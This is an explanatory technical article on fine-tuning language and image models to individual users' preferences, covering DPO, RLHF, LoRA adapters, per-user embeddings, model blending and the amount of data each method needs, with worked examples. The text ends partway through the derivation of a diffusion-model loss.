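# Fine-tuning language and image models on individual users' preferences, and how much data it takes

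## What changes when a model is trained on one person's preferences?

Personalised preference training adjusts a generative model, a program that writes text or makes pictures, to one user's taste. The user compares outputs and picks the better one, and training then changes the numbers inside the model to make outputs like the preferred ones more likely. Developers already train models this way on the pooled judgements of many people, and the personalised version uses one user's judgements instead. People who type the same request often want different things from it. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an expert and a beginner who ask about the same concept. According to the survey, the main obstacle is that one person's interactions with a system are often too few for a model to learn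 much from them.

### What the two kinds of model produce

A language model works with tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in that vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and preference training adjusts that product. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that a high probability means the text is typical, not that it is correct. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, of which GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion. Training sets the weights by running the model over existing text and repeatedly adjusting each one slightly to make the actual next token more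 probable.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which work by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took a real image $x_0$ and mixed it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, so the image is nearly intact after the early steps and only noise after the last. A neural network estimates $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$, and training reduces the squared error of the estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives an encoded version of the user's prompt. Modern text-to-image models commonly denoise a compressed version of the image and decode it at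 the end, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026).

Some image models use other designs. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) classes OpenAI's GPT Image as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. The paper classes FLUX.1-dev as a flow-matching model, and notes that Google has not published enough about Gemini's image generator for anyone to classify it.

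Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more specific set of data. The model keeps most of its earlier abilities, and its behaviour shifts towards the new data.

### From choices to scores

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking which one a person preferred. If the record also identifies the person, it is a user-specific annotation. Comparisons are popular because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, choosing the better of two answers often takes less effort than writing a good one.

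A label is only a choice, and training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one output depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Since only the gap enters the formula, adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, and no set of pairs can show whether a person thought both outputs were bad. The model also can't represent circular preferences, which real people sometimes have. If someone usually prefers A to B and B to C, the formula implies that they usually prefer A to C.

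A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically build one from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. They then fit it to the pairs by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the output the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If the reward model gave the person's actual choice a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31. If it had the scores the other way round and gave that choice 27%, the penalty is 1.31.

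### Two routes from pairs to a changed model

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fit a reward model and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Left unchecked, this second stage drifts towards strange outputs on which the reward model is wrong, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

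$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. The penalty also preserves variety in the answers.

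This objective has an exact solution. The best model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1. The better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta=0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore turns a mild preference into a near certainty, which matters when people disagree. The rescaling requires summing over more possible answers than any computer can handle, so developers approximate the solution by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov and colleagues describe this procedure as complex and often unstable.

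Their alternative, direct preference optimisation or DPO, rests on turning the exact solution round. If the best model follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward sum is $Z(x)$. It depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both outputs of a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training:

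$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first fraction divides the probability of the preferred answer under the model in training by its probability under the frozen copy. Its logarithm is positive if training has made that answer more likely. The second fraction does the same for the rejected answer. The difference between the logarithms, times $\beta$, serves as the score gap. The function $\sigma$ converts the gap into a predicted chance that the person would choose as they did. The negative logarithm penalises a low prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the pairs.

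At the first step both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the prediction for every pair is 50%. Each update raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, weighting each pair by how wrongly the model currently orders it. The weight starts at 0.5, drops to about 0.05 for a pair whose gap has reached 3 in the right direction, and approaches 1 for a pair whose order is badly wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate. They tested models with only up to 6 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards, but later work on personal training uses the same loss. Image models need a modified version because the probability a diffusion model assigns to a finished picture is hard to compute.

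### LoRA adapters

Neither route requires changing every weight. If they did, most methods that keep something separate for each user would be impractical, because each user would need a full copy of the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them, called an adapter. A model's layers are largely matrices, or grids of weights. They replaced a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $W_0+BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$ but far fewer adjustable numbers. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. At rank 4, meaning $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, there are only 98,304 numbers to train. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. On GPT-3, this reduced the file for one adapted version from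 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the original model, compared with 35 terabytes for full copies. A server can keep the large model in memory and swap adapters for different users. Merging an adapter into the main weights avoids any slowdown, but the whole batch must then use that adapter, which makes it harder to serve different users in the same batch. The technique also works for image models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports preference training of models with 2 and 8 billion weights using only rank-128 adapters.

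### What pooled training does with disagreement

Pooled training uses preference labels from many people without giving the model information about who provided each label. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to prefer a given answer over another. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption may be reasonable for matters such as factual accuracy and safety but fails for others, such as style.

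Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the failure with a subjective question to which 51% of users prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. A model with no information about the user can always give A, which disappoints 49% of users every time, or it can give A and B in proportion to their support, which disappoints everyone about half the time. These options distribute the disappointment differently, but its average rate is nearly the same, at 49% for the first and just under 50% for the second.

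Li and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled labels reproduces the share of raters on each side, and they call the result majority voting. That term is a little too strong for the reward model alone, which in this example would learn a score gap of only 0.04. How often the final model gives A depends on how strongly the next stage optimises for that score. If the starting model was indifferent between A and B, the exact solution above gives A 51% of the time with $\beta=1$, 60% with $\beta=0.1$ and 98% with $\beta=0.01$. So with strong optimisation, a very slight majority can determine nearly every output.

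When raters split unevenly, the pooled estimate fits the smaller group worse. It is an average weighted by group size, so if 90% of raters share one preference and the rest share another, the estimate is nine times as far from the minority's true preference as from the majority's.

How much could a system gain by knowing who is asking? Barreto and colleagues treat the matter as a game. Let $z(h)$ be the probability that user $h$ prefers A to B. A player who must commit before the user appears satisfies a share $\mathbb{E}[z]$ of users on average with A, or $1-\mathbb{E}[z]$ with B, and can do no better than the larger of the two. A player who chooses after seeing the user gets $\max(z(h),\,1-z(h))$ each time. For every single user that quantity is at least $z(h)$ and also at least $1-z(h)$. Averaging over users preserves both inequalities, and therefore

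$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z,\,1-z)\big]\;\ge\;\max\big(\mathbb{E}[z],\,1-\mathbb{E}[z]\big)$$

Choosing an answer once the user is known can never do worse on average than choosing one answer for everyone. The two do equally well when the same answer is the better choice for every user, so personalising gains nothing. In the 51/49 example, the average rises from 51% to 100% if preferences are firm, and from 50.8% to 90% if each user sticks to their side only 90% of the time.

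The inequality assumes that the player knows $z(h)$. A real system has to guess it from a few labels, and the guarantee does not hold if the guesses are bad. When users have firm preferences split 51 to 49, guesses about individual users must be right more than 51% of the time to beat the pooled answer, and with a 90/10 split that threshold rises to 90%. Personal training can therefore help most, and needs the least accurate guesses, where people are evenly divided. Where they mostly agree, as Barreto and colleagues also find, a model that ignores identity is often the better choice, since a personal model may need more examples to reach the same accuracy.

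*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with different tastes tend to ask different things, so even a pooled model can pick up some of what a user wants from the prompt alone.

Personalized training replaces the single score $r(x,y)$ with one that also depends on the user, $r(x,y,u)$, and fits some weights or vectors to each user. In principle, this adds only a small data requirement, a rater ID on each label, which need not reveal who the rater is. Some methods give each user an adapter or a short learned vector. Others learn a common set of qualities, called reward features, and fit only how much each user cares about each one.

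### Taste, likeness and style

The word "personalisation" also covers two neighbouring tasks that need different data. One is teaching an image model a particular face, pet or object. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a text-to-image model on three to five photographs of a single subject, such as a dog, captioned with a rare token followed by the word "dog". After about 1,000 training steps, which took about five minutes on one data-centre chip of the time, the token worked as the dog's name, and users could ask for pictures of that dog in front of the Acropolis. A few photographs are enough because they show what the model has to learn, but they don't show whether the dog's owner prefers watercolours. That taste has to be inferred from what the owner's chosen pictures have in common, and each preference label contains much less information than a photograph, at most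 one bit.

The other related task is imitating someone's writing. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to produce passages by 30 living authors from descriptions of their content. Ordinary people usually provide less text to learn from, and *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that models given five samples of an everyday author's writing in the prompt still struggled to match the style. Xie and colleagues also distinguish replicating what a user does from catering to what the user wants. These can differ completely, since someone who writes two-line emails may like long explanations, but they coincide when the user asks for a draft to send under their own name.

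### Training time and inference time

A system can use information about a user at two points. Training-time personalisation fits weights or vectors to the user before the user asks anything. Inference-time personalisation leaves the weights unchanged and adapts the output as the model generates it.

Kirk and colleagues personalised Llama 3.1 models from 2024 for the same people both at training time and at inference time. For the training-time version, they used P-DPO, a personalised variant of the DPO loss, to learn ten vectors from each user's past ratings, and placed those vectors before every prompt. The vectors don't correspond to words, so people can't read them. For one inference-time version, a second language model condensed the user's demographics, stated wishes and rated conversations into a short profile in plain English, which the user could read and correct. The profile was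 added to the instructions of an otherwise unchanged model. According to Kirk and colleagues, deployed products also typically personalise by adding context to the prompt.

The distinction concerns where information about the user ends up, since the same kind of information can be used with or without changing the model's weights. *EXACT* (2026) starts from preference pairs, as DPO does, but uses them to identify explicit attributes that the user likes, then steers generation towards those attributes without changing the weights. Such methods avoid the computation needed for training and are attractive when a user has supplied only a handful of examples.

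## How is a language model fine-tuned for one user?

Developers can adapt a language model to one user by training a separate reward model or adapter for that user, by feeding a short vector learned for that user into a shared model, or by blending several models each trained for one named quality, such as brevity. The method determines what kind of data the system can learn from and how much it must store for each user.

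### A reward model for one user

The most direct way to apply RLHF to one person is to fit a reward model to that person's preference pairs alone, and then train a language model to produce answers it scores highly. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, whose reward model has very few adjustable numbers per user, run the second stage as a loop:

1. For every prompt in the user's training set, the language model generates several candidate answers.
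2. The user's reward model scores the candidates and ranks them.
3. Training updates the language model on the ranked candidates, and the next round starts from the updated model.

The update in step 3 has two common forms. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the best-ranked answer and trains the model to reproduce it token by token. Online DPO builds preference pairs from the ranking and applies the DPO loss to them. "Online" means that the pairs come from the current model, so they change during training. Thonet and colleagues also carry the best answer from each round into the next round's candidates, starting with the answer the user originally chose, so the best available score never falls.

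They prefer this loop to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that many RLHF systems use, partly for a reason specific to training on one user's preferences. PPO uses the raw scores, and one user's reward model may give scores between −1 and 1 while another's gives scores between −20 and 20. Settings that work for one user can therefore make training unstable for another, whereas a ranking is the same on either scale. PPO also has to train an additional network to estimate future reward, which is hard to justify when a user has supplied only a few dozen labels.

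The user labels nothing new during the loop. Ordinary DPO trains only on the outputs that the user compared, whereas a reward model can score as many new answers as the developer generates. But those scores are estimates of the user's preferences. If the answers a user chose happened to be long, the reward model may score answers higher just for being long, and the loop will then make them longer and longer. Repeating the loop for every user also takes a lot of computation. With 50 prompts, eight candidates per prompt and three rounds, the system generates and scores 1,200 answers for one person.

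Tuning stores the user's preferences in the language model, usually in an adapter. A developer can instead skip this tuning and use the reward model to pick the best of several answers from an unpersonalised model, as Li and colleagues mention. The system must then store a reward model for each user, which means 3 billion numbers per person if the developer fine-tunes all the weights of a 3-billion-weight reward model.

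### One adapter per user

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a LoRA adapter for each user directly on what that user had written or done in the past, without a reward model. They called the method One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of techniques that includes LoRA.

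Llama 2 7B was first fine-tuned on the task with other people's data, so that the personal adapters would not have to learn the task itself. Each user then got an adapter of rank 8 on two matrices in every layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, so one adapter has about 4.2 million numbers and takes 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per number. Training 100 adapters one after another took between 12 minutes and 12 hours, or about 7 seconds to 7 minutes per user, depending on the length of the users' histories.

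Each training example pairs an input with the user's own output, for example a paper's abstract with the title its author gave it, or a film's description with the tag a viewer chose. Training raises the probability of that output, using the same next-token loss that trains an ordinary language model. If the user's history contains only tweets, the adapter trains on them as plain text.

Unlike preference pairs, a user's history contains no rejected outputs, and it can't show which of two machine-written answers the user would rather read. But a title the user wrote contains far more information than a single choice between two answers, and people write titles in the course of their normal work. OPPU is therefore better suited to imitating what a user does than to producing outputs the user would prefer.

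Tan and colleagues tested the method on LaMP, a benchmark of personalisation tasks, using the 100 users with the longest histories for each task. Their average history ranged from 56 items for film tagging to 960 for product ratings. In film tagging, the shared model chose the user's tag 47.8% of the time, and the personal adapters raised this to 60.0%. Placing the four most relevant items from the user's history in the prompt did slightly better, at 62.2%, and combining the two reached 64.5%. The benefit was much smaller for news headlines, where ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap between the generated headline and the user's own, rose from 0.186 to 0.191.

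Adapters had a clearer advantage when the user's history did not match the request. Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 least relevant items in each user's history and asked the model which of two papers a researcher had cited. Accuracy was 62.6% with one retrieved item in the prompt, 65.9% for the shared model with no history, and 68.3% with adapters, the same as adapters reached with the full history.

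These experiments used a model from 2023, and later reruns had more mixed results. Cao, Zhang and colleagues repeated OPPU on Llama 3.1 8B in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026). Film-tagging accuracy again improved, from 59.5% to 67.9%, and the average error in predicted product ratings fell from 0.29 to 0.22 stars. Headlines did not improve, and scholarly paper titles got slightly worse. Adding retrieved history to the adapters reduced film-tagging accuracy to 54.2%, whereas Tan and colleagues had found that the two worked best together.

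Can a history be turned into preference pairs after all? Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, manufactured the missing rejected answers. Their method, CoPe, starts from a trained OPPU adapter. For each past input, the model without the adapter writes three candidate answers. CoPe then computes how much more probable each candidate $y$ is under the model with the adapter, $\pi_u$, than under the model without it, $\pi_0$:

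$$\log\pi_u(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

The adapter has moved furthest away from the candidate with the lowest value, so that candidate becomes the rejected answer. The user's own text becomes the preferred answer, and DPO continues training the adapter on these pairs. CoPe also uses the same comparison to choose each token when it generates text. With both changes, CoPe scored better than OPPU on all five writing tasks that Bu and colleagues tested. For example, its ROUGE-1 was 0.392 against OPPU's 0.378 for abstracts, and 0.205 against 0.203 for headlines.

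However, no user rejected those answers, and some might have been acceptable. The pairs teach the model to sound less generic, which is only part of what it could learn from a user's real comparisons. The gain also failed to replicate in *PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Li, Zhou and colleagues of 2024), which compared the two methods on the same five kinds of task with a closely related Mistral 7B model. CoPe scored below OPPU on every measure. *PLUME* used larger adapters and longer training, so the comparison doesn't show which of the differences was responsible.

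A user with their own adapter can keep it on a private device, delete it, or retrain it without affecting anyone else. But storage grows in proportion to the number of users, and an adapter with millions of numbers can easily overfit a short history. Tan and colleagues note that OPPU trains the adapter on the user's whole history, including tastes the user has since abandoned. Each user in their experiments had data for only one task, so the results don't show how well one adapter would work for someone's emails, reports and film tags together.

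### One shared model with a learned vector for each user

P-RLHF, a framework by Li and colleagues (2024), uses one language model for all users and puts what is specific to each user in the model's input. A language model converts every token into a vector before processing it. P-RLHF adds a few extra vectors, called the user embedding, before the prompt's vectors. They act like the words of an instruction, but training sets their values directly, a technique called soft prompting. If users have described themselves or what they want in writing, that text also goes into the input, so the learned vectors only have to supply what the description leaves out.

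In the simplest version, user $i$ has the embedding $e_i=e_0+o_i$, where $e_0$ is common to all users and $o_i$ is the user's own offset. Li and colleagues usually used ten vectors per user. In a model with a width of 4,096, that makes 40,960 numbers for each person, about a hundredth of an OPPU adapter. A second version represents each user as a weighted mix:

$$e_i=V\cdot w_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{i,k}\,V_k$$

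Here $V$ is a bank of $K$ embeddings shared by all users, and $w_i$ is user $i$'s list of $K$ weights. With $K=10$, the system stores ten numbers per user. The bank has about 410,000 numbers, regardless of how many users there are. This helps users who have given few labels, because everyone's labels help shape the bank and a user's own labels only have to determine the weights. But the system can represent only users whose taste is some combination of the embeddings in the bank.

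A new user has no weights yet. For this case the system learns a generic embedding, under the identifier $u_0$, that captures what the users in the training data have in common. The loss, called P-DPO, trains the personal and generic embeddings together:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\;&\alpha\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\\
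+\;(1-&\alpha)\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,u_0)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,u_0)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Both lines are the ordinary DPO loss on the same preference pair. The first uses the embedding of the user who gave the label, and the second uses the generic embedding. Both keep any written description of the user in the input. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. At $\alpha=0$ the loss does not use individual users' learned embeddings, and at $\alpha=1$ it does not train the generic embedding to stand in for unknown users.

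Take one pair, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Call the difference between the two logarithms, before multiplication by $\beta$, the margin. Suppose that it is 2.0 with the user's embedding and −1.0 with the generic one. Compared with the frozen model, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are then $e^{2}\approx7.4$ times as high when the model has this user's vectors, and only 0.37 times as high when it has the generic ones. So the model has already learned that most people would choose the other answer and that this user is an exception. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives score gaps of 0.2 and −0.1, which correspond to predicted chances of 55% and 47.5% that the user would choose as they did. The loss is

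$$0.5\times\big[-\log\sigma(0.2)\big]+0.5\times\big[-\log\sigma(-0.1)\big]=0.5\times0.598+0.5\times0.744\approx0.67$$

Before fine-tuning, both margins are zero and the loss is 0.69. The improvement is slight because a small $\beta$ requires large margins. A predicted chance of 95%, for example, requires a margin of about 30, which for a 200-token answer is a change of only 0.15 per token in log probability.

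The next training step increases both margins. The personal line of the loss changes this user's weights $w_i$, the shared bank and the language model's own adapter. The generic line changes the generic weights, along with the same bank and adapter. Its gradient is slightly larger here (0.026 per unit of margin, against 0.023) because its prediction is worse. If another user made the opposite choice on this pair, that label would lower the generic margin, which would settle at zero if equal numbers of users made each choice. The two users' personal margins can keep growing in opposite directions because each user has separate weights.

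Li and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users. They took comparisons of summaries made by ten workers and replaced the real choices so that seven workers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. With a 6-billion-weight model from 2021, pooled DPO ordered 59% of all ten workers' pairs correctly, but only 25% of the pairs from the three in the minority. P-DPO raised these figures to 91% and 94%. It also learned to write empty summaries for the minority workers, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as a success, since an empty summary is the shortest possible. But it also illustrates a danger, because a real person who likes short summaries doesn't want an empty one.

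In the same test, one vector per user was nearly as good as ten, at 89%. Mixing from a bank of five embeddings matched separate vectors, but a bank of two reached only 73%. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised accuracy for the ten known workers to 94%, but accuracy for unknown workers fluctuated wildly during training, which is the reason for keeping the generic line. These results depended on a large number of labels, more than 23,000 comparisons in total from the ten workers.

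In a second test, each of six artificial users followed one instruction, such as preferring concise answers or answers that only a PhD student could understand. Each user had between 8,200 and 9,400 labels, taken from data that Jang, Kim and colleagues produced with GPT-4 for *Personalized Soups* (2023). P-DPO was never given the instructions, but GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a pooled DPO model in 91% of comparisons, and to those of the untrained model with the instruction in its prompt in 70%. Because GPT-4 both made the labels and judged the answers, the test favours a model trained on its choices. The base model, Tulu 7B, dates from 2023, and a current model would probably follow a one-sentence instruction much better.

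The third test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with language models. The training set had 6,431 comparisons, so a typical person had contributed only a handful. GPT-4o played the part of each user and judged the answers. The best version of P-DPO, with a bank of 100 embeddings, won or tied in 66% of 76 comparisons with pooled DPO. This is weaker evidence of personalisation than it appears, because a tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. Half of the 20 users were also absent from the training data. P-DPO could use only the generic embedding for them, so any gain there did not come from learning their individual tastes. Kirk and colleagues later had PRISM participants judge a P-DPO version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves, and found that its advantage over pooled training was small.

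The shared model takes less storage than separate adapters and is already of some use to a new user. But the developer must collect all users' labels in one place, with identifiers, and train on them together. Deleting a user's vector later does not undo the changes their labels made to the shared weights.

### Blending models trained on named qualities

Jang and colleagues avoided collecting labels from each user altogether. They trained separate models for individual qualities and then averaged the weights of the ones a user asked for. If $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ are the chosen models, the blend is

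$$\pi=w_1\pi_1+w_2\pi_2+\dots+w_n\pi_n,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where the sum runs over the models' weights, number by number. This can work because all the models start from the same original. Each one equals the original plus a change, $W_0+D_i$, so an equal blend of three equals $W_0+\tfrac13(D_1+D_2+D_3)$. It contains a little of every quality. It also contains each of them at only a third of full strength, which is a built-in cost of combining many preferences.

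Jang and colleagues tested six preferences in three opposed pairs: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or full answers, and a friendly or an unfriendly manner. Each simulated user had one preference from each pair, which allowed eight combinations. For 10,000 prompts, a larger model wrote candidate answers and GPT-4 judged them according to one preference at a time. The researchers fitted reward models to these judgments and used PPO to train a version of Tulu 7B for each preference. They then compared blends of these models with other methods on 50 prompts per combination. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers judged the results, and ties did not count. The crowdworkers applied assigned preferences rather than their own.

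Jang and colleagues mainly compared the blends with a single model trained on all eight combinations at once, with the preferences written in its prompt. The blends got 53% of the wins when GPT-4 was the judge, but only 44% when crowdworkers were. Against the original model with the preferences in its prompt, the blends got 55% of the wins from GPT-4 and 62.5% from the crowdworkers. So blending worked better than prompting an old 7-billion-weight model, but the crowdworkers preferred the results of training on the combinations directly. These figures may slightly overstate how well the trained models did, because the same 50 prompts were used to decide which version of each model to keep.

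Blending is easier to extend to new preferences. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic manner, the number of combinations doubled to 16. The rival method had to be retrained on all 16, while blending required training only two more models. GPT-4 then preferred the blends in 59% of the comparisons that had a winner. With $n$ pairs of opposed preferences, blending covers $2^n$ combinations but requires training only $2n$ models.

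The method collects labels for each quality instead of for each user. A few thousand labels for "concise" can be used for everyone who wants concise answers, and each user only has to make a choice or set a few weights. But users have to know what they want and find it on the list. Someone who likes dry understatement can't get it by mixing "friendly" with "sarcastic", and someone who prefers some answers to others but can't say why won't know what to choose. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are not limited to a predefined set and change over time.

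### Learning the shared parts from data

Later work keeps the idea of recombining shared parts but learns those parts from users' data, so nobody has to name them. *PLUME* applies this within a LoRA adapter. Training on all users' past inputs and outputs first produces a common adapter, $BA$. The matrix $A$ compresses a layer's input to a small number of directions, and $B$ expands the result again. PLUME then puts a small square matrix $c_u$ between them for each user:

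$$W_u=W_0+s\,B\,c_u\,A+s'\,b_u a_u$$

The matrix $c_u$ can strengthen, weaken or mix the common directions, much as a Personalized Soups user weights named qualities, but the common directions have no names and may not correspond to anything a person could describe. They may also miss some of a user's habits, so each user gets a small additional adapter $b_ua_u$, of rank 4 in the main version. The constants $s$ and $s'$ set the strength of the two parts.

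A smaller version, PLUME-s, uses one personal adapter for all the layers and adds only a rank-1 correction in each. This design is based on a finding in *PLUME* that the changes an OPPU adapter makes in different layers are very similar, often scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means the same up to rotation and rescaling.

On Mistral 7B, with 200 users who had long histories, these smaller adapters performed about as well as OPPU. PLUME, PLUME-s and OPPU had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.417, 0.412 and 0.415 for abstracts, and 0.215, 0.243 and 0.238 for headlines. OPPU needs 168 million weights per user, PLUME needs 11.4 million, and PLUME-s needs 3.7 million, or about 2.2% as many as OPPU. The paper gives 3.1%, which doesn't match its own counts.

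The saving depends heavily on which OPPU adapters are used for comparison, though. The ones in this test had rank 64 and were about 40 times as large as the original OPPU adapters of Tan and colleagues. PLUME's adapters are nearly three times the size of the originals, and PLUME-s adapters are only 12% smaller than the originals. The experiment does show that most of a very large personal adapter is redundant.

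Cao and colleagues' method, TAP-PER, uses learned input vectors, as P-RLHF does, but trains on past inputs and outputs, as OPPU does. It stores eight vectors per user, or about 33,000 numbers. For each request, a shared network computes eight more vectors from the user's past records, giving more weight to recent and relevant ones. The table compares the personal storage these methods require, at two bytes per number.

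| Method | What the system stores for each user | Numbers per user | A million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPU, rank 64 | An adapter on all the main matrices | 168 million | 336 TB |
| PLUME | Mixing matrices and a rank-4 adapter | 11.4 million | 23 TB |
| OPPU, original | A rank-8 adapter on two matrices per layer | 4.2 million | 8.4 TB |
| PLUME-s | Mixing matrices and an adapter shared across layers | 3.7 million | 7.4 TB |
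| P-DPO, separate vectors | Ten input vectors | 40,960 | 82 GB |
| TAP-PER | Eight input vectors, without the stored history | 32,768 | 66 GB |
| P-DPO, bank of ten | Mixing weights | 10 | 20 MB |
| Personalized Soups | Weights for three qualities | 3 | 6 MB |

In film tagging, TAP-PER scored 75.1%, compared with 67.9% for OPPU on the same model. TAP-PER's score fell to 65.7% without the eight stored personal vectors and to 73.3% without the vectors computed from the history, so most of the gain from personalization on this task came from the stored vectors. For product ratings, the vectors computed from the history mattered more.

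Using those vectors requires storing the user's history in a processed form, which takes up about 8 kilobytes per record. A history of 1,000 records takes up 8.2 megabytes, almost exactly as much as an original OPPU adapter, unless the developer compresses or trims it. A user with no records gets the unpersonalised model.

Cao and colleagues also simulated users whose data arrive in instalments. Updating only the eight vectors after each instalment steadily improved the results for paper titles, where histories are long. It helped much less with film tagging, where users supplied just a few new examples at a time. Updating the shared network as well brought both tasks to within about a point of retraining from scratch.

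## How is an image model fine-tuned to one person's taste?

Like a language model, an image generator can store a user's taste, usually in an adapter or a short learned vector. But the DPO loss has to change, because nobody can compute the exact probability that a diffusion model assigns to an image.

### DPO without probabilities

Whereas a language model can reach a given sequence of tokens along only one path, a diffusion model can arrive at the same picture through countless sequences of noisy images, and the picture's probability is a sum over all of them. Wallace and colleagues got round this in 2024 with their method Diffusion-DPO. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, restate its loss and then personalise it. The derivation has four steps:

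1. Give the score to the whole denoising sequence instead of the finished picture. The algebra of DPO then works as before, and the awkward sum $Z$ cancels.
2. Replace the sequences through which the model would have reached the picture, which are impractical to sample, with sequences made by adding noise to the picture.
3. Treat the log probability of a sequence as a sum over its $T$ steps, draw one step at random, and multiply by $T$. Taking the average over steps outside the logarithm gives an upper bound on the loss, and training minimises that bound.
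4. Use the fact that each denoising step follows a normal distribution. Comparing two models' probabilities for a step then reduces to comparing their squared errors in estimating the noise.

The result is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\,\Delta\big)\Big]$$

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta=\;&\Big(\|\epsilon^{+}-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{+},c,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon^{+}-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^{+},c,t)\|^2\Big)\\
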